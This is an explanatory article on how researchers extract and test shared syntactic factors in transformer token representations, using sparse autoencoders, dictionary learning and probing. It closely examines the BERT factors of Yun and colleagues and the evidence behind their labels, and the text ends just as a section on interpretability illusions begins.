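# Shared syntactic factors in transformer token representations: how they are found and tested

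## Token representations, shared factors and syntactic structure

A transformer language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. As it processes a sentence, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. These lists contain a good deal of grammatical information, such as whether a noun is plural, which phrase a word belongs to, and which noun is the subject of which verb. Shared syntactic factors are components that recur in the lists across many words and sentences. Each factor seems to track one grammatical pattern, such as a run of adjectives or a plural subject.

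Linguists look for shared syntactic factors because they want to know how much syntax a system can learn from prediction alone. People who study the internals of neural networks look for them because they want to know the units in which a model computes. Software can extract thousands of components from any large set of vectors, but it is much harder for either group to show that one of them represents plural subjects in general rather than a handful of common plural nouns.

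### From tokens to vectors

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which may number from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer gives every token a new vector of the same length (512 numbers in the original transformer). A token's vector at a given layer is its token representation at that layer. Other names for it in papers are "hidden state", "contextualized embedding" and "activation vector". A nine-token sentence in a 12-layer model yields 108 token representations.

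Take one of the textbook's own examples, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Apart from information about position, the starting vector for *cabinet* is the same in every text. Attention is the step that ties it to this particular sentence. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin give first, the output of attention for token $i$ is a weighted sum of the vectors of that token and the tokens before it:

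$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} x_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1, and a token gets a larger weight the more similar its vector is to that of token $i$. Real models multiply the vectors by learned matrices before they compare them, so training decides what counts as similar. They also run several of these comparisons side by side, as separate attention "heads", and one head may give most weight to a distant noun while another gives most weight to the previous word. After attention, a small feedforward network transforms each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their results to what was already there, an update that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

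$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token representation after layer $\ell$. (Models differ in where they rescale the vector along the way.) So the representation of *cabinet* at a high layer is its starting vector plus a long series of additions, many of which came from other words.

Some of those additions carry grammatical information because it helps the model predict the next token. At the last layer, the model converts the vector at *cabinet* into probabilities for the next token. The correct verb is *are* rather than *is*, because it must agree with *keys*, three tokens back. The vector at *cabinet* can reliably make *are* more probable only if attention has carried over the information that the subject is plural. Training reduces prediction error, so it favours weights that do this.

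The example assumes a causal model, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of this literature, is bidirectional. It learns by filling in hidden words, and each token's vector depends on the tokens on both sides. BERT's vector for *keys* can therefore contain information about the verb that follows, unlike a causal model's, so a factor found in one kind of model may have no counterpart at the same word in the other.

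### Constituents, dependencies and agreement

The same sentence shows the grammatical notions that the case studies rely on. A constituent is a group of words that acts as a unit. *The keys to the cabinet* is a constituent called a noun phrase, and the word *they* can replace it. It contains the prepositional phrase *to the cabinet*, which contains another noun phrase, *the cabinet*. This nesting can be drawn as a tree.

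A dependency links a word to the word it grammatically depends on. *The* depends on *keys*, and *keys*, the subject, depends on *are*. (Annotation schemes differ on some links, including those around forms of *to be*.) Every word except one depends on exactly one other word, so the dependencies also form a tree, with words rather than phrases as its nodes.

Number agreement requires a verb to match its subject as singular or plural. In *the keys to the cabinet are*, the verb *are* matches *keys*, although the singular noun *cabinet* is next to it. Researchers often use such sentences because matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. A model that still ranks *are* above *is* must be using either something closer to the sentence's actual structure or a memory of similar strings.

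### A representation as a weighted sum

Nearly all the methods in the case studies start from one equation. They treat the representation $x_i$ of token $i$ as

$$x_i = b + \sum_{k} a_{ik} f_k + r_i$$

The vectors $f_k$ are the factors and $b$ is a constant offset. Both are the same for every token, which makes the factors shared. The activation $a_{ik}$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in the representation of token $i$. The remainder $r_i$ is whatever the factors and offset don't account for. For example, with invented numbers, the vector at *cabinet* might be 2.1 times a "plural subject still waiting for its verb" factor, plus 0.8 times an "inside a prepositional phrase" factor, plus 1.5 times a "furniture" factor, plus the offset and a remainder.

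The equation does not determine a unique set of factors. For example, the vector (3, 1) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), and infinitely many other pairs of factors would also rebuild it exactly. Each method therefore adds its own constraint. Principal component analysis finds a small number of factors, at right angles to each other, that capture as much of the variation as possible. Factor analysis leaves its factors free to rotate, so the analyst needs a further criterion to fix them. Dictionary learning allows a very large number of factors, often more than the vector has numbers, but lets only a few be active on any one token. Some researchers also work with a subspace or a region, that is, a group of directions taken together, where a single direction seems too narrow.

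In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend sparsity with the intuition that a collection of texts may span a great many concepts, while a single text contains very few. This fits topics well but grammar less obviously, since a single noun has a number, a role in its clause, a place in a phrase and a depth in the syntax tree all at once. A sparse method may still separate these properties, but sparsity does not guarantee that the resulting factors will match linguists' categories.

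### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is now the most common tool for dictionary learning on language models. It is a small network that researchers train on the token representations of a finished model, usually from one layer. Its encoder turns a representation $x$ into a longer list of activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the representation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

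The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero in the simplest version. The correspondence with the general equation is exact: the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the factors, the entries of $z$ are their activations, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the remainder. Factors of this kind go by the name of features. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

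The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the activations and pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The L1 penalty grows with the size of an activation, so it shrinks even the features that ought to be active, as *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) points out. For example, if a representation contains one unit-length factor at strength $a$, the activation that minimizes the network's loss is $a - \lambda/2$. A factor with strength below $\lambda/2$ gets an activation of zero, which makes it hard to tell whether the factor is faintly present or absent.

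The TopK rule avoids this by dropping the penalty, which leaves only the reconstruction term in the loss. The encoder keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes this as choosing K of n vectors and reconstructing the input as their weighted sum. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, so a comma gets as many as an ambiguous verb. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of how linguistic representations develop during training, lists other variants, including JumpReLU, which sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

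Nothing in either loss mentions grammar. A relative-clause feature will appear only if having one helps to rebuild the vectors cheaply.

### Searching without labels and probing for a known property

In probing, the researcher chooses a property in advance, such as subject number, labels a set of tokens as singular or plural, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the token representation. If the classifier is linear, it learns a direction in the vector space, so probing can also find a shared factor. But it only looks for the property the researcher chose, so a probe for number won't reveal that the model also tracks runs of adjectives.

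Peng and colleagues think this difference explains why SAEs have such a mixed record. They summarise an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues, who built 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and compared classifiers trained on SAE activations with classifiers trained directly on the representations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. The SAE classifiers did not perform better in any setting. In a separate test by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including logistic regression and plain prompting, beat the SAE. This is because an SAE's reconstruction leaves out information, which can only hurt a classifier. The classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, do not directly test syntax, but the argument about lost information still applies. For detecting a known property such as grammatical number, a probe is probably the better choice.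 SAEs and related methods are useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to list, but researchers must then work out what each factor is.

### Syntactic, lexical and topical patterns

Suppose a factor is highly active on *keys* in the example sentence. If its other strong examples are "she lost her keys" and "the piano has 88 keys", the pattern is lexical, because the same word recurs. If they are "the locksmith drilled the bolt" and "a drawer with a broken latch", the pattern is topical, because the subject matter recurs while the words vary. If they are "the letters from the lawyer were late" and "the dogs behind the fence bark", the pattern could be syntactic, because both sentences have a plural noun with a prepositional phrase attached but share no content words or subject matter.

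The examples that activate a factor often fit more than one explanation. Legal prose is full of long noun phrases, so a factor for legal subject matter and a factor for long noun phrases will pick out many of the same passages. English relative clauses often begin with *who* or *which*, so a factor that tracks these two words will look like a relative-clause factor unless it is tested on a phrase like "the man I met", which has a relative clause but neither word. A factor that tracks position could also look like a subject factor, since English subjects tend to come early in the sentence. Claiming that a factor is syntactic therefore mostly means claiming that subject matter, specific words and position don't explain it.

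### Four kinds of evidence for a label

Researchers usually begin by reading a factor's top-activating examples to find what they have in common. This is impractical for thousands of factors, so they often give a language model some texts with high activations and some with low ones and have it name the shared concept. Most labels come from reading examples, which also quickly reveals when a label is wrong. For example, "plural subject" is wrong if half the strongest examples have singular subjects. But reading the examples cannot show which of two labels is right if both fit. It also covers only the strongest activations, and a factor may be moderately active on thousands of tokens that look quite different.

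A stricter test uses held-out text, which played no part in choosing the label. In Peng and colleagues' procedure, a language model marks whether the concept is present in fresh texts, and the score is the agreement between those marks and the factor's activations. For syntax, hand-annotated sentences can replace the language model's marks. The test rules out labels that fit only the examples that suggested them, and it counts the cases that the factor misses. But it does not separate properties that often occur together. In English, the subject is so often the first noun in the sentence that a factor for either would also score well as the other.

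Probes share this weakness. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in these models, found that 85% of 147 studies that used probes reported recovering syntactic information. The success rate was about the same for every phenomenon. Yet when researchers test how models handle sentences, the models do far worse on some phenomena than on others. If probes succeed equally well on phenomena that the model handles badly, their success is weak evidence that the model uses the information.

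Researchers can separate properties that normally occur together by changing the input, usually with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property under test. For agreement, four versions are better than two: *the key to the cabinet*, *the keys to the cabinet*, *the key to the cabinets*, *the keys to the cabinets*. At the last word, a factor for subject number should depend on the number of the first noun and not the second. A factor for the number of the nearest noun would depend only on the second, and a factor for any nearby plural word would respond to both. Repeating the test with many different nouns addresses the possibility that the factor responds to particular words. Number is still not the only difference, since *keys* also differs from *key* in spelling and frequency. The test also shows only what activates the factor, not whether later parts of the model depend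 on it.

To test whether a model uses a factor, a researcher has to change the factor's activation while the model is running and measure the effect on the output. The researcher can set the activation to zero, raise it, or replace it with the value from another sentence. Suppose that removing a supposed plural-subject factor at *cabinet* in *the keys to the cabinet* makes *is* more likely and *are* less likely, while removing a random direction of the same size does not. This is evidence that the factor affects the verb, but the label "plural subject" could still be wrong, because a factor that promotes plural verbs whatever the subject would pass the same test. A null result is also ambiguous, because other factors may carry the same information. Large changes can make results harder to interpret too, because they can produce vectors that never occur in normal use.

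### Which phenomena and methods researchers have studied

Graichen and colleagues provide the best available data on how often researchers gather each kind of evidence. They collected 636 candidate papers, with a cut-off at the end of July 2025, and kept 337 that tested syntactic knowledge in transformer language models. Their database sorts the methods into probing, behavioural tests, which compare a model's outputs, and mechanistic interpretability. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the last of these, in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, as reverse-engineering a network's internal computations. Probing studies of bidirectional models fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, after an influential critique of the method. Purely observational methods still make up 81% of the total, and interventions are uncommon.

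The coverage is also uneven in other respects. English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results (58% with its variants). Researchers most often study constituents and dependencies, agreement, parts of speech, hierarchical structure and word order. They have much less often studied phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. Examples are binding, which governs what a word like *himself* can refer to, and filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as *what* appears far from the place where it belongs, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find". About 62% of the articles cover only one category of phenomenon.

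The review's evidence on performance comes mainly from BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes an item when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The average over the published results is 72%. Median scores are above 85% for the three agreement categories, but below 75% for binding, quantifiers, the licensing of words like *ever*, and island effects, which are restrictions on where a question word can come from. Scores for ellipsis are also high, though BLiMP covers only a special case of it.

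The 72% is an average over small and large models from several years of research, so it is not a good estimate of what a current system can do. The best model with complete results, RoBERTa-large, matched or beat human accuracy in 7 of 11 categories. Models that do well on one phenomenon also tend to do well on the others. In the review's regression, bidirectional models scored about nine points higher than causal ones, but the largest models in the sample were all causal, so these data can't show whether the gap persists among the largest models.

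In a second regression, on 1,577 accuracy scores that include other languages, agreement and parts of speech again score highest. Hierarchical structure scores lower, although it is highly formal, and binding shows no reliable deficit. Models therefore only tend to do better on form than on meaning, and the difference depends partly on the test sentences.

Of the probing-based studies, 56 report the layer where their probes worked best, most often a middle layer. These studies generally describe the syntactic information there as stronger, and do not claim that other layers lack it. Among the 140 mechanistic papers, 79% claim clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, but that figure is based on the papers' own conclusions, and positive findings are easier to publish. The critical minority mostly report that models rely on surface patterns. Graichen and colleagues note that performance on agreement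 and binding often drops when sentences contain rare or invented words, whereas a purely structural rule would apply regardless of the nouns.

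## Phrase patterns found in BERT by sparse coding

Sparse coding is an older form of dictionary learning that works without an SAE's trained encoder. Yun, Chen and colleagues applied it to BERT in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) and read the strongest examples of each factor. Some factors tracked a single word, such as the verb *left*, while others tracked arrangements of several words, such as lists of nouns or several adjectives in a row. The multi-word factors are early candidates for shared syntactic factors. The paper prints enough examples for readers to check its labels, some of which fit badly.

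### Earlier work on word embeddings

Researchers first used the method on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what such a vector contains when the word has several meanings. *Tie* can be a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening, yet it has only one vector. They argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

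$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

The equation alone doesn't determine the senses, because the same vector can be written as a weighted sum in many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore split the vectors of all words at once, using a shared set of about 2,000 components and at most five per word. A component for clothing then has to help rebuild *shoe* and *jacket* as well as *tie*. The five components for *tie* concern clothing, league seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last is a mistake, which Arora and colleagues say is common for the final component or two.

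They also repeated the procedure from different random starting points, and a large fraction of the components came out nearly the same. This check is useful because a component that appears in only one run may be an accident of the optimization. They found about 100 components that looked meaningless and suspected that grammar and function words were partly responsible.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, learned 1,000 factors from 300-dimensional word embeddings, and some of these captured grammar. To name a factor, they weighted each word's activation by the word's frequency and read the top words that together made up 20% of the total. One factor's list has about 70 words and begins with *strongest*, *funniest* and *largest*. It also includes *worst* and *most*, which lack the ending *-est*, so the factor probably tracks superlatives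 and not just a spelling. Adding four times this factor to the vector for *good* gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was *best*. Fewer than 10% of the factors were hard to name, and some of those grouped rare words together, or frequent ones.

In another case, spelling did produce a misleading activation. The embedding method fastText builds word vectors partly from fragments of words, and its vector for *sing* had an abnormally high activation on a factor that Zhang and colleagues had named "present tense". They attributed this to the letters *ing*.

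Superlatives and tenses are properties of single words. A word embedding gives *fox* the same vector inside a list and outside one, so it can't contain a factor for a noun list or a relative clause. Zhang and colleagues suggested studying transformers next, and two of them, Yubei Chen and Bruno Olshausen, did so with Zeyu Yun and Yann LeCun.

### One dictionary for all the layers

The model is a version of the general weighted sum without the offset:

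$$x = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

Here $x$ is a vector of 768 numbers representing a token in the 12-layer BERT. The columns of $\Phi$ are the factors, the entries of $\alpha$ are their activations, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Most entries of $\alpha$ should be zero, and none may be negative. A factor can therefore be absent or present to some degree, but it can't represent singular with positive activations and plural with negative ones. Arora and colleagues had found that most weights were non-negative even without this rule. They explained that the topics under discussion account for a word's appearance better than the topics that are not.

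Yun and colleagues pooled the representations from all layers and learned one dictionary from them. They justified this by noting that a transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so whatever an early layer adds is still part of the sum later on. A single dictionary also lets researchers follow the same factor from layer to layer. The drawback is that BERT may represent one property in different directions at different layers, in which case the dictionary will contain two factors with no visible connection.

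Neither the factors nor the activations are known at the start, so training alternates between them. With the dictionary fixed, the first step finds activations for a batch of 200 token representations:

$$\min_{A \ge 0} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - \Phi A \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \alpha_i \rVert_1$$

The columns of $X$ are the representations, and the columns $\alpha_i$ of $A$ are their activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, familiar from the SAE. The next step holds the activations fixed and adjusts the factors slightly, to reduce a weighted version of the error:

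$$\min_{\Phi} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert (X - \Phi A)\,\Omega \rVert_F^2, \qquad \lVert \Phi_j \rVert_2 \le 1$$

The diagonal matrix $\Omega$ contains $1/\sqrt{f(x_i)}$ for each token $x_i$, where $f$ is the frequency of that token in the text. Squaring the error turns this weight into $1/f$. If *the* occurs 10,000 times, each occurrence has a weight of 1/10,000, and all of them together have the same weight as a word that occurs once. The published formula has $\Omega$ between $\Phi$ and $A$, where the matrix sizes don't match, so the form given here follows the purpose that Yun and colleagues describe.

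The weighting stops *the* and *a* from dominating the dictionary, but it also affects which grammatical patterns the method can find. English has only a few relative pronouns and thousands of rare nouns, and the weighting gives all occurrences of *which* together no more influence than those of one rare surname. A relative clause can still affect the vectors of the nouns and verbs around it, but a factor that mainly helps to reconstruct *which* itself does little to reduce the weighted error.

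Training took 200,000 of these alternating steps, or roughly two days on one graphics card. For each batch, an algorithm called FISTA ran for up to 1,000 iterations to find the activations. An SAE instead computes them in a single pass through its encoder, which is much faster but only approximates the best activations. The two methods are otherwise closely related, and later SAE papers such as *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) cite both Yun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

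### Why sparsity picks one solution

The L1 penalty for rebuilding the vector (3, 1) depends on which factors are used. With the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations are 3 and 1, so the penalty is 4. With the diagonal factors (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length one, the activations are 2.83 and 1.41, so the penalty is 4.24. A single factor along (0.95, 0.32) points in the same direction as the vector, so its activation and the penalty are both about 3.16. If all of these factors are in the dictionary, the optimization will use the last one.

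This comparison requires a limit on factor length. Without it, the dictionary could contain the factor (30, 10) and rebuild the vector with an activation of 0.1, so the penalty would hardly matter.

The same dictionary has to encode many vectors, so a factor along (0.95, 0.32) is useful only if many tokens lie close to that direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the first number measures how far a token belongs to a row of adjectives, and the second measures how strongly the text expresses an opinion. In a collection full of reviews, the two will often occur together in similar proportions. One combined factor then incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones, even though a linguist would want them apart. Sparsity makes the solution definite, but which combinations have a low penalty depends on the text.

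### Following a factor through the layers

To find out where in BERT a factor becomes strong, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer and called the result its importance score at that layer. The scores form a smooth curve across the layers. Factors whose curve peaks early and then slowly declines mostly track a meaning of one particular word. Those whose curve rises and peaks after layer 6 mostly track phrases, sentence patterns or longer stretches of text. The same calculation on the 768 individual numbers in BERT's token representations, without sparse coding, gives curves with no clear pattern.

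The word "importance" is an overstatement, since the score measures only how strong a factor's strongest activations are, and a high score doesn't show that BERT needs the factor. The curves are smooth partly because each layer's output contains its input, so neighbouring layers share much of their content. Yun and colleagues had to read the examples to tell phrase patterns from patterns that span a whole passage, because the curves don't show the difference.

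Factor 30 is Yun and colleagues' best-tested word-level case. At layer 0, before BERT has used any context, its strongest examples include different uses of *left*, such as the left hand, the left wing of a party and a man who left his family. At layer 2, most of the strongest examples use *left* as a verb, and at layer 4 all of them do. Yun and colleagues checked this on sentences containing *left* from the Brown corpus, in which annotators have marked the part of speech of every word. The factor's average activation was the same for verbs and other uses at layer 0, differed at layer 2 and differed more at layer 4.

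A classifier then used only the layer-4 activation of factor 30 to predict whether each *left* was a verb. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its verb predictions that were right with the share of verbs it found, was 96.5. A BERT model fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging scored 96.3, and an older tagger scored 94.1. The comparison favours factor 30, because the taggers must label every word in a sentence, while the classifier learned one cut-off for one word. The classifier also needed labelled examples to learn that cut-off. Still, the result shows that one factor, found without labels, contains nearly all the information needed to tell whether *left* is a verb.

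Yun and colleagues assign the factor the sense "leaving, exiting", which is narrower than their own examples. The fifteen contexts in the appendix include a story left unfinished, a government that left thousands unemployed and a man who left everything to his son, none of which involves a departure. "The verb *left*" is a better label. The factor reflects a grammatical distinction between verb and non-verb, but it is confined to one word, so it is a lexical pattern rather than a shared factor for verbs.

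### Sentence-level factors

For ten of the later factors, Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest examples at each of four layers and counted how many fitted the factor's label. The labels and percentages below are theirs, though some labels are shortened or reworded. The "kind" column is based on what the printed examples have in common.

| Pattern | Kind | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
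|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of nouns | syntactic | 8.0% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Occupation followed by a name | syntactic and topical | 15.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Unit conversion in parentheses | typographic | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Institution with abbreviation | typographic | 0% | 15.5% | 39.0% | 63.0% |
| Sports season as two years | typographic | 0% | 100% | 85.0% | 95.5% |
| Span of years | typographic | 97.0% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
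| US city and state | typographic and topical | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 77.5% |
| African names | topical | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Something unfortunate happened | topical | 94.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doing something again | topical | 74.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The noun-list factor is the strongest syntactic candidate in the table. One of its examples lists hares, badgers, foxes and weasels, and another lists boxing, chess, cycling and drama. The two lists have no nouns or subject matter in common, but each is a series of nouns joined by commas and each draws its items from one category, so the factor might track either property. A list of unrelated nouns, a list of verbs and a list joined by *and* instead of commas would help separate these explanations, but the published tests include none of them.

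The occupation factor mixes syntax with subject matter. "Music writer Jeff Weiss" and "numismatic historian Roger Burdette" have the same structure, a description followed by a name. Nearly all of the printed contexts also concern a critic, historian or journalist and continue with a verb such as *notes*, *suggests* or *estimates*. The factor may represent the attribution of opinions in encyclopedic prose.

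The typographic patterns include unit conversions like "4 m (13 ft)" and institution names like "Federal Communications Commission (FCC)". Both have a fixed order of elements, so they can resemble syntax, but the order comes more from editorial habit than from English grammar. The unit-conversion factor seems to respond to parentheses in general at earlier layers. At layers 4 and 6, the strongest contexts that Yun and colleagues show are cast lists and journal references such as "40(2)". At layer 8, they are mainly unit conversions.

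The three topical factors already fit their labels well at layer 4, probably because a single word is often enough to recognise an African name or a misfortune. Most of the patterns that depend on an arrangement of words do not fit until layer 6 or 8, though the span of years is an exception. This agrees with the review by Graichen and colleagues, in which syntactic probes most often worked best in the middle layers. A factor can also have a low percentage at an early layer, such as layer 4, because it is barely active anywhere in that layer, which makes its top 200 examples there more or less arbitrary.

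All these figures are shares of the 200 strongest examples, so they measure how many of those examples fit the pattern, not how much of the pattern the factor catches across the text. In a text with 10,000 noun lists, a factor that was highly active on 200 of them and zero on the rest would score 100%, and so would a factor that was active on all of them.

The 200 examples are also not fully independent. For the factor labelled "doing something again", the fifteen contexts printed for layer 10 come from only ten passages, five of which appear twice in slightly different excerpts. Yun and colleagues also did not do their count on new text with annotators who hadn't seen the label, the kind of check the Brown corpus provided for *left*.

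### The edited sentences for factor 35

Yun and colleagues gave factor 35, labelled "consecutive adjective", a more demanding test. They took one of its top examples, which describes an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", edited it in several ways, and measured the factor's activation at layer 8.

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
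| Other positive adjectives: *delightful, lively, exciting, interesting* | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives: *unfortunate, heartbroken, annoying, boring* | 8.2 |
| New sentence: a book is "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| Three adjectives removed, leaving *thrilling* and *silly* | 7.8 |
| Neutral words: *natural, smooth, rock, electronic* | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives replaced by an unknown-word marker | 5.3 |
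| Unrelated sentence about a game with balloons | 0.0 |

The first replacement is good evidence against a purely lexical explanation, because four new adjectives lower the activation by only 0.3. Negative adjectives lower it only slightly more, so the factor does not require positive adjectives.

Factor 35 seems to respond to evaluative wording as well as to a row of adjectives, which is harder to reconcile with its label. Cutting the row from five adjectives to two lowers the activation by 1.7, while keeping its length and making four of the words neutral lowers it by 3.3. If the factor tracked only the row, shortening it should have the larger effect. The evidence is slightly weaker because *rock* is normally a noun, so the neutral version also disrupts the row of adjectives, which could account for some of the drop.

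The version with unknown-word markers is consistent with the same interpretation. Like the shortened sentence, it keeps *thrilling* and *silly*, but it also keeps the longer list's commas. It still scores 2.5 points lower, so the list's punctuation is not what raises the activation. However, three unknown words in one short list are unusual input for BERT and may disturb the representation in ways unrelated to adjectives.

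The strongest examples from earlier in the paper give some support to the evaluative reading. Almost all of them come from reviews. One praises the album *Stankonia* because it "reeks of artful ambition rendered with impeccable skill", which is a judgement but contains no consecutive adjectives.

The balloon sentence adds little, since it differs from the original in nearly every respect. The two most informative sentences are missing. One would have a row of adjectives but no opinion, such as "a long, narrow, wooden, unpainted table", and the other an opinion but no row of adjectives, such as "critics loved the album from start to finish". All but two of the sentences are versions of the same original, so the drops may differ in size on other text.

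The L1 penalty would favour a single factor for adjective sequences and opinion if reviews supplied most of the adjective sequences in the training text. BERT may still separate the two, since another factor in the same dictionary may track adjectives without the opinion.

### Labels that don't match their examples

The appendix lists fifteen contexts for each of about a dozen sentence-level factors at layer 10. These contexts are only a small part of the top 1,000, but readers can use them to roughly check the labels.

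Factor 99 is labeled "past tense", and all fifteen contexts contain a past-tense verb. The verb is *ranked* in six of them, as in "Rolling Stone ranked it the best song of 2009". In three others, a company *released* a record or a comic, and the rest use *rated*, *listed*, *described*, *noted*, *considered* and *began releasing*. In every context, a publication, critic, ratings board or company judges or issues something, usually a song, game or film. Past-tense verbs are extremely common in this kind of text, so a general past-tense factor should have a more varied list. The label "a publisher or reviewer did something to a work" fits better, although the factor could still be moderately active on other past-tense verbs.

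Factor 25 is labeled "Attributive clauses", another name for relative clauses. Ten of its fifteen contexts contain an obvious one, such as "Argentina, which ranks 17th", and another contains the reduced form "decathlon consisting of ten". The remaining four contain none, including one that gives the median income of females after that of males and one that moves on to the second floor of a building. But in all fifteen, the text seems to describe the second of two parallel items, such as a chronic stage after an acute stage, one aircraft after another, or one motorway exit after the previous one. Relative clauses are common in that position because English often uses them to describe items in turn.

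If factor 25 tracks relative clauses, it should be active on "the man who arrived late was hungry". If it instead tracks the second of two parallel descriptions, it should be inactive on that sentence and active on "the first room was dark and the second was bright". Parallel structure is also a syntactic pattern, so the factor may well be syntactic even if its label is wrong.

The label for factor 134, "transition sentence", is vaguer than the examples. In fourteen of the fifteen contexts, a new clause with its own subject begins partway through a sentence, usually after *but*, *and* or a semicolon. Eight of the contexts use *but*, so the factor might partly track contrast or that one word. Still, the subject matter varies far more than for factors 35 and 99. One context contains "telegraph lines quickly spread the news", and others introduce a television network, a racing driver and a set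 of gun turrets. A clause boundary is also a standard syntactic notion. Factor 134 might be the most general syntactic factor in the appendix, though Yun and colleagues did not test it further.

A grammatical description and a topical one fit the possessive factor, number 51, about equally well. Fourteen of its fifteen contexts contain a possessive *s*. Some of these lack the apostrophe, which suggests that the factor doesn't depend on it. But apart from one letter, the possessors are all books, albums, songs, games, novels and films. A few contexts such as "the dog's tail" would help to decide between the two descriptions.

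### Token weights and longer patterns

The factors that depend on the most context include factor 322, which is active on the opening of a biography, and factor 297, which is active on repetitive passages. A whole paragraph may contribute to such an activation, so Yun and colleagues used LIME, a general method for explaining a model's output, to estimate each token's contribution.

They make many copies of a passage and replace random tokens in each with an unknown-word marker. BERT processes each copy, and they record the factor's activation at the chosen position. They then fit a linear model that predicts the activation from which tokens are still present:

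$$\text{activation} \approx \sum_t w_t h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is present and 0 if it is masked. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, and a penalty keeps the weights small. Masking a token with a large positive $w_t$ tends to lower the activation, and masking one with a negative weight tends to raise it. The procedure runs twice, and the second run keeps only the tokens with the largest weights from the first.

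For the biography factor, the highest weights fall on names, dates of birth, family relations and careers, so the factor draws on more than the word *born*. For the repetition factor, the repeated wording ranges from a song title to a list of airline passenger classes. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects nearly identical vectors whatever they represent. That would make the factor abstract, though it concerns repeated strings more than syntax.

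The linear model gives each token a fixed contribution, which suits biography patterns better than repetition patterns. A repetition depends on both copies of a phrase, since masking either one removes it, but the linear model can only split the contribution between them. Yun and colleagues show token weights only for these longer patterns. Weights could also have helped to interpret factor 25, because high weights on the earlier parallel item would favour the parallel reading, while a high weight on *which* alone would favour relative clauses.

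Neither the token weights nor the edited sentences change a factor inside BERT, so it is unknown whether BERT's predictions depend on any of these factors.

### The case for looking without a list

Yun and colleagues present the method as a complement to probing. They argue that most probing tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, are too simple to reflect what a model can do, and that it is hard to tell from probes where in the model a property arises. Their main argument is that a probe can only confirm a structure the researcher already had in mind. The dictionary included patterns that few people would have trained a probe for, such as measurements followed by a conversion in parentheses and sports seasons written as two years.

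This argument is convincing for discovery but weaker for location, because researchers can train a separate probe at every layer and the importance score has its own problems. Discovery still depends on whoever names the factor. Someone who expects relative clauses may see them in the examples for factor 25 and overlook the parallel items. Yun and colleagues put many more factors on a public website to counter the suspicion that they had picked only attractive cases.

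The search results also depend on the text. The printed contexts read like encyclopedia articles about subjects such as warships, albums and football seasons, and many of the unexpected patterns are conventions of that genre. A collection of conversations would contain few unit conversions and probably fewer rows of adjectives from critics. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar effect with word embeddings. The vector for *king* contained a bedding factor when trained on the general web, where people sell king-size mattresses, but not when trained on Wikipedia.

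## Whether a factor's strongest examples show what it represents

The choice of text affects both which factors a method finds and what they seem to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron in the same model seemed to represent something else when they changed the text.

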